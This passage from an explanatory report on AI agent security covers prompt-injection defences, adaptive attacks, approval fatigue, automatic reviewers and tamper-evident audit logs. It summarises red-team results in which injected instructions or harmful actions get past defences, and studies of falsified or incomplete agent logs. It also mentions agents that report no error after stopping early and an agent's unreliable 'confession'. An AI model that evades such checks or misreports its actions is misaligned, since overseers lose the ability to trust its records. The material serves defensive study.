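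The first policy accounts for most of the improvement on AgentDojo, and the model wrote it before it could see any hostile text. The solver's guarantee did not contribute to the 1.0% result, because in that setting the software approved every expansion. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and always rejects an attacker's address, and few real reviewers are likely to be that reliable.

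Progent reduced the agents' task success only slightly or not at all. When a model instead chose a list of whole tools before each run, the agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. Never updating the first policy also lowered task success compared with approving every expansion. Denying all expansions gave the best security of the automatic settings, but the agent then could not carry out the tasks in Alice's email. A person could review expansions with little interruption, since only 6% of policy changes were expansions.

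Models that resist injection well have less to gain. Without Progent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. With it, 0.5% did.

Shi and colleagues also tested a multi-agent system, with a coordinator and six specialists for areas such as banking, email and web browsing. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even without Progent, slightly fewer attacks succeeded than against single agents, which seems to contradict the argument that messages between agents increase the danger. Shi and colleagues suggest that separating the specialists kept attacks from spreading but made coordination harder, since the system completed slightly fewer tasks.

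However, the experiment tested only one system against one set of standard attacks, which may not have been designed to pass from agent to agent. The researchers also applied a single policy to the whole system, because all the agents worked for the same user. They describe separate policies for each subagent but did not test them. The experiment therefore does not show how well a system can limit delegated rights or prevent a case like Tom's.

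### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark's fixed attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although earlier tests had found success rates near zero for most of them. One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 4.8% of AgentDojo's attacks had succeeded against a model trained this way.

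Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including an automated one, and found that they raised attack success only slightly. That is encouraging, but developers who test their own defence may miss what a determined outsider would find. Progent has an advantage over defences that rely entirely on the model's resistance, because an attacker who has taken over the model still can't make a call that the policy blocks. The attacker has to influence the policy, get someone to approve an expansion of it, or do harm with the calls it already allows.

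Progent also does not cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a false account balance in a report to Maria. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this gap and adds that people easily make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to keep untrusted text from influencing which steps the agent takes. A model writes a plan from the user's request alone, as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Maria's invoice, the plan might be to read the amount and account number, check the account against the supplier list and make the payment. Text in the invoice can supply the amount, but it can't add a step to the plan.

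CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a restricted environment that permits email can't stop an injected instruction from sending private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block such a message because it checks the data's origin before each tool call. The paper also notes that some features of Python make the plans hard to analyse in advance, which weakens the guarantees.

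The separation also makes the agent less flexible, because a plan written before the agent reads Alice's email can't include the tasks the email contains. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces task success, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that developers can apply without any special software. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

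- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Maria's agent has all three, since it reads a supplier's email, sees the firm's accounts and makes payments. The firm could accept invoices only from verified senders, deny the agent access to the accounts, or have Maria confirm each payment.

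Splitting the properties among several agents is not enough to satisfy the rule. If one agent reads the emails and sends a summary to another that can see the accounts and make payments, the second agent also processes untrustworthy input.

Meta warns that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule allows an agent that never reads outside text to have the other two properties, and that agent could still delete a live database. Meta reports no tests of the rule. When an agent needs all three properties, Meta's main remedy depends on how carefully people review requests.

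### When approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission requests.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one dangerous request.

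Anthropic therefore commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how the decisions overlapped. Some of its counts are calculated from those that Anthropic reports.

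| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, 110 of these would still have got through, so the testers would have stopped only six.

The testers' own code was not at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The comparison does not show how many safe commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

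According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger. An approval gate is therefore likely to work better if it is used rarely and for decisions that matter. The firm could approve payments to known suppliers automatically and ask Maria only about new accounts.

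### Automatic reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than a person, reviews each tool call. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

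To see how auto mode performed in real use, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. As graded by another language model, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's report that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, since the most active programmers may also be the quickest to adopt it.

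Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

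| Agent and model | Without a reviewer | With an automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude results are weak evidence about the reviewer, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI's reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, which is better evidence that automatic review helps. The zero for Claude comes from only 72 different scenarios, so it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% of scenarios.

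The attackers had tuned their attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the models in the table and their reviewers. Anthropic also commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when it lacks context about the environment, and still recommends running agents in isolation. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

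## Audit records, and the rules that require them

If Maria's agent pays €1,200 into the wrong account, someone has to find out who requested the payment, which rule allowed it and where the account number came from. Permission checks alone aren't enough to establish this, and the investigation may take place months later, perhaps after the firm has replaced the model. A debugging trace may contain the answers, but an audit log also has to be credible to people who don't trust the firm's version of events.

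### What to record about a tool call

A usable record of Maria's payment might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria, accounts clerk | For whom the agent was working |
| Agent and model | payment agent 2.4, with the exact model version | Whether the same fault could recur today |
| Run and parent run | run C, started by run A | Which job the payment belonged to |
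| Authority | credential 5531, valid for one payment | What gave the agent access |
| Tool and arguments | pay €1,200 to the account ending in 417 | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy decision | allowed under version 3 of the payment policy | Which rule let the call through |
| Approval | Maria, for this amount and this account | Whether a person agreed to this payment |
| Result | accepted, with the bank's reference number | Whether the money left the account |
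| Time | of the request, approval and result | Whether the approval came first |

The software should also record the calls it blocks, because a series of refused payments may be the first sign of an attack. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that settings show only what an agent could do, so a record of the run is needed to show what it did.

An action's arguments, such as the amount of a payment, are easy to overlook in audit records. According to Zhao, a draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for these records, including the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A log that records only "payment made" can't show whether Maria approved the amount and the account. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for auditing an agent's action and treats whether the action broke a policy as undecidable if a required field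 is missing.

### Links between runs

Suppose three agents handle Maria's request.

| Run | Parent run | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | orchestrator | received the request and started B and C |
| B | A | invoice reader | read the supplier's email and returned an account number |
| C | A | payment agent | paid €1,200 into that account |

If the account number is wrong, the record of run C shows only that the agent paid the account in its instructions. An investigator can follow the parent identifier from C to A, and from there to B, whose record shows that the number came from the email. Without these identifiers, the investigator would have to match payments to emails by time, and on a day when the firm pays 300 invoices, several emails could match the same payment.

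OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing ordinary software, already gives each unit of work its own identifier, its parent's identifier and an identifier for the whole trace. But Liu and colleagues found that agent frameworks log in different formats, and these logs may not record which agents exchanged information. An investigator then has to infer the links from the messages.

Parent identifiers also don't show what information the agents passed on, so the log needs the text each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs whose logs contained only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of these runs.

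### Storage and privacy

A log that copies an agent's full context at every step can take a lot of space. In the earlier calculation of runaway costs, an agent read about 2.1 million tokens in 100 steps, but only about 41,000 of them were new. The log would therefore be about 50 times as large as one that stores each piece of text once and lists which pieces the model could read at each step. That list is worth keeping because, in the case of the deleted emails, it would have shown whether compaction had removed the instruction to wait.

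Complete logs also contain material that a firm should protect, such as bank details and private emails. Privacy law may require the firm to erase some of it, while an auditor wants proof that nobody has altered the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents an authorization system for agents, meets both needs by encrypting the contents and storing a separate fingerprint of them. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the fingerprint and the decision. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly recommends keeping sensitive material apart from the fingerprints that prove its integrity.

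A fingerprint can still reveal a value that is easy to guess. Someone who suspects it stands for a payment of less than €10,000 can compute the fingerprint of every such amount and look for a match. A system can prevent this by adding a long random number to the contents before computing the fingerprint, and later erasing the number along with the contents.

### How a hash chain works

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a text. With a good hash function, finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log that uses hashes to reveal changes. The hash $h_i$ of each entry depends on the entry itself, $e_i$, and on the hash before it:

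$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

In a toy version, the chain starts from 0, and each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the payment and dividing by 97. Someone then changes the second payment from €80 to €90.

| Entry | Original payment | Stored hash | Payment after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 36 | €1,200 | 36 |
| 2 | €80 | 52 | €90 | 62 |
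| 3 | €460 | 10 | €460 | 13 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that entry 2 should have the hash 62, not 52. If the forger also changes the 52 to 62, entry 3 no longer matches. But a forger who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash too, and the chain will verify. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain.

To prevent this, the firm can regularly give the latest hash to someone outside its control. An outsider who has the original 10 can tell that a chain ending in 13 is a forgery. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing the latest hash in a public log or in storage that doesn't permit changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that without such a step, the auditor still has to trust the company that runs the log.

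### A valid log can still be false

Hashes protect an entry only after the software has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a programming agent, by adding a hash chain to its log and then making the software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

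Logs can also omit things unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across 365 unaltered records from five agents, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

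Zhao uses two possible histories to prove a general limit. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can confirm that every email had permission.

A second record that the agent's software doesn't write can help expose changes to the agent's log. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, kept that record outside the agent, and compared it with the agent's log. An item found only in the outside record points to an omission, and one found only in the agent's log points to a fabrication. On runs with GPT-5.5, they detected 64 of 66 alterations with rules they had fixed beforehand, and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

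The researchers tested programming agents in their own environment, and each alteration changed only one item. In a company, a different team would have to keep the second record, or the same people could falsify both. The model provider could also keep it, since its stored copies of the calls matched the outside record exactly.

Few developers seem to have such a check. Dai and colleagues found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that ran the agent. They used language models to examine the frameworks and required the models to quote the code for each verdict. The study's human check did not cover this finding.

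### Testing a company's claim

Zhao applies this to a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The claim is too vague to check unless the firm also says which policy applied, which emails and period it means, which records would show whether it is true, and who writes them. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, each of which needed prior approval for its recipient and attachment.

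For one of these emails, the records from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway match, and the server recorded a user's approval. For another, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the second email disproves the claim. It does not show what the user meant by the click or who is legally responsible.

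The server's log for a third email is missing. The policy may or may not have been followed, so the right verdict is "undecidable". The gateway also recorded four emails, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the extra one, or a person may have used the same account.

One counterexample can disprove a claim about every email, but confirming the claim requires evidence that covers all of them. The method seems sound, but Zhao has not tested how well auditors would do with it.

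### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Asking the agent what happened, instead of comparing logs, may produce an answer no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's "confession", especially if the relevant part of the run is no longer in its context. An agent that stops too early may also reply fluently and report no error, a problem that Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call silent failure.

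Having another model review the record doesn't remove the need for an independent log either. In Dai and colleagues' tests, three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the agent's record, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But the models were poor at noticing that a record was false. The most discerning model flagged 49% of altered records as altered, along with 5% of clean ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%.

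The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words.

### Finding the agent and the step

Even a complete and truthful log may not show where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled all but one of these systems, each for a particular task.

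A step counts as a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, the benchmark blames the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\}$$

Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They usually couldn't test their judgement. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that annotators have no guaranteed correct action to replace the wrong one, and can't rerun the rest of the job from that point.

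In the original study, showing a model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going through the log step by step worked best for naming the step, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, barely better than the 11.6% expected from random guessing.

Later methods are much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads between agents, looks separately for unproductive loops, and then asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (2026) learns representations of the steps that make the decisive one easier to identify. The table gives the share of runs in which each approach identified the exact step.

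| Approach | Hand-built system | Automatically built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues' methods, without the correct answer to the task | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| *ReCast* | 33.3% | 45.4% |

The small differences mean little because the hand-built system has only 58 runs, so one run changes a score by 1.7 percentage points. CHIEF, an older method, also scores five to six points higher in Liao and colleagues' comparison than in *ReCast*'s.

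Better logs also help. Chen and colleagues built another benchmark from 220 failed runs, recording both the inputs and outputs of each step. A model-based investigator, also given the correct answer to the task, identified the right step in 30% of runs with full records and 17% without the inputs and system descriptions. Letting it rerun parts of the job raised this to 33%.

Failures seem to be much easier to attribute when a system has one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer version of Who&When because existing methods already solved nearly all of them. Splitting a job among several agents may therefore make its failures harder to explain.

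### When no single step is to blame

Some failures may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied a single agent in simulated airline and retail customer service, where software can check whether the correct actions would still have led to the right result. They looked in each failed run for the first database change that made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable.

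The labels for such runs usually mark the point near the end where the agent gave up. Always choosing the last step, without reading any of the run, therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the set of runs. A method may score well on such a benchmark only because it has learned where the labels tend to be.

The definition also affects which agent is blamed, even when the log is the same. Suppose the bank subagent omits the €30 fee, and a verifier that should have caught this approves the entry. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the bank subagent is responsible, because correcting its message would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the mistake was recoverable until the verifier missed it.

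A tool that identifies the wrong step in at least half of all runs is an unfair basis for assigning liability, but it can still help a developer decide where to look. On part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, *ReCast*'s top five candidates included the labelled step 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across runs, their weak methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for failures in the hand-built system, which helps in deciding what to repair.

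Audit records are more useful for accountability when they show who gave each agent its authority and who approved its actions. If a payment agent trusted an account number from an email, the person who designed it to do so may bear more responsibility than the last step in the log suggests.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding text here. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, as adopted in 2024, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep the logs they control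 for at least six months.

Under a July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the logging and oversight duties for high-risk systems in Articles 12 and 14 start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that pays a firm's suppliers probably would not.

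Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article also has no separate rule for several agents, so it is unclear whether a subagent's record must identify its parent. A system might well be able to record events and still leave an investigator unable to connect Maria's request to the payment.

Other texts are more specific but don't create legal duties by themselves. The table gives their status in September 2026, as Zhao reports it.

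| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System, from the internet standards body IETF | working draft | Audit records must reveal tampering, and a click in the agent's interface is not authorization by itself |
| AI 300-1, from the US standards institute NIST | first public draft | Documentation of datasets and models, with whole systems left for later |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from OWASP | published guidance | Includes advice to log the arguments of tool calls |
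| ISO/IEC 24970 | final draft | Logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard | awaiting approval | Logging |

The "must" requirements in the IETF draft apply only to developers who choose to implement it. NIST's draft covers the model and not the system around it, so it has no defined place to document an approval gate and is poorly suited to describing how several agents share work and authority.

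Zhao suggests that standards should require each approval to cover an action's exact arguments, and should require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. These proposals fit the evidence from Dai and colleagues well. The second writer's record should contain only the fields needed for the check, because it creates another store of sensitive data.

### What developers disclose

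*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. These included chat assistants that can use tools, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

| Subject | What the public information showed |
|---|---|
| Traces | 10 agents gave detailed traces of their actions, and 6 showed only summarised reasoning |
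| Usage monitoring | 12 had none, or only notified users who had reached a usage limit |
| Permissions | 8 consumer agents limited what their tools could do |
| Isolation | 9 ran in a restricted environment or virtual machine |
| Stopping | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, and 4 that could act autonomously had none |
| Identification | 7 published stable details that let websites recognise them |

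A stop button can also stop more than it needs to. On some business platforms, a firm could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If one agent started paying the wrong account, the firm might have to stop all the others too.

A website's own log can be the second record in an audit only if the site can tell which visitors were agents. Six of the agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

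An agent may have a feature that Staufer and colleagues found no information about. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since.

The public documents for business platforms often didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. This is a particular problem because the platform can't anticipate every use of its agents, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Before giving such an agent access to its accounts, a firm should check that it can export the record of a single run, including the runs of any subagents.
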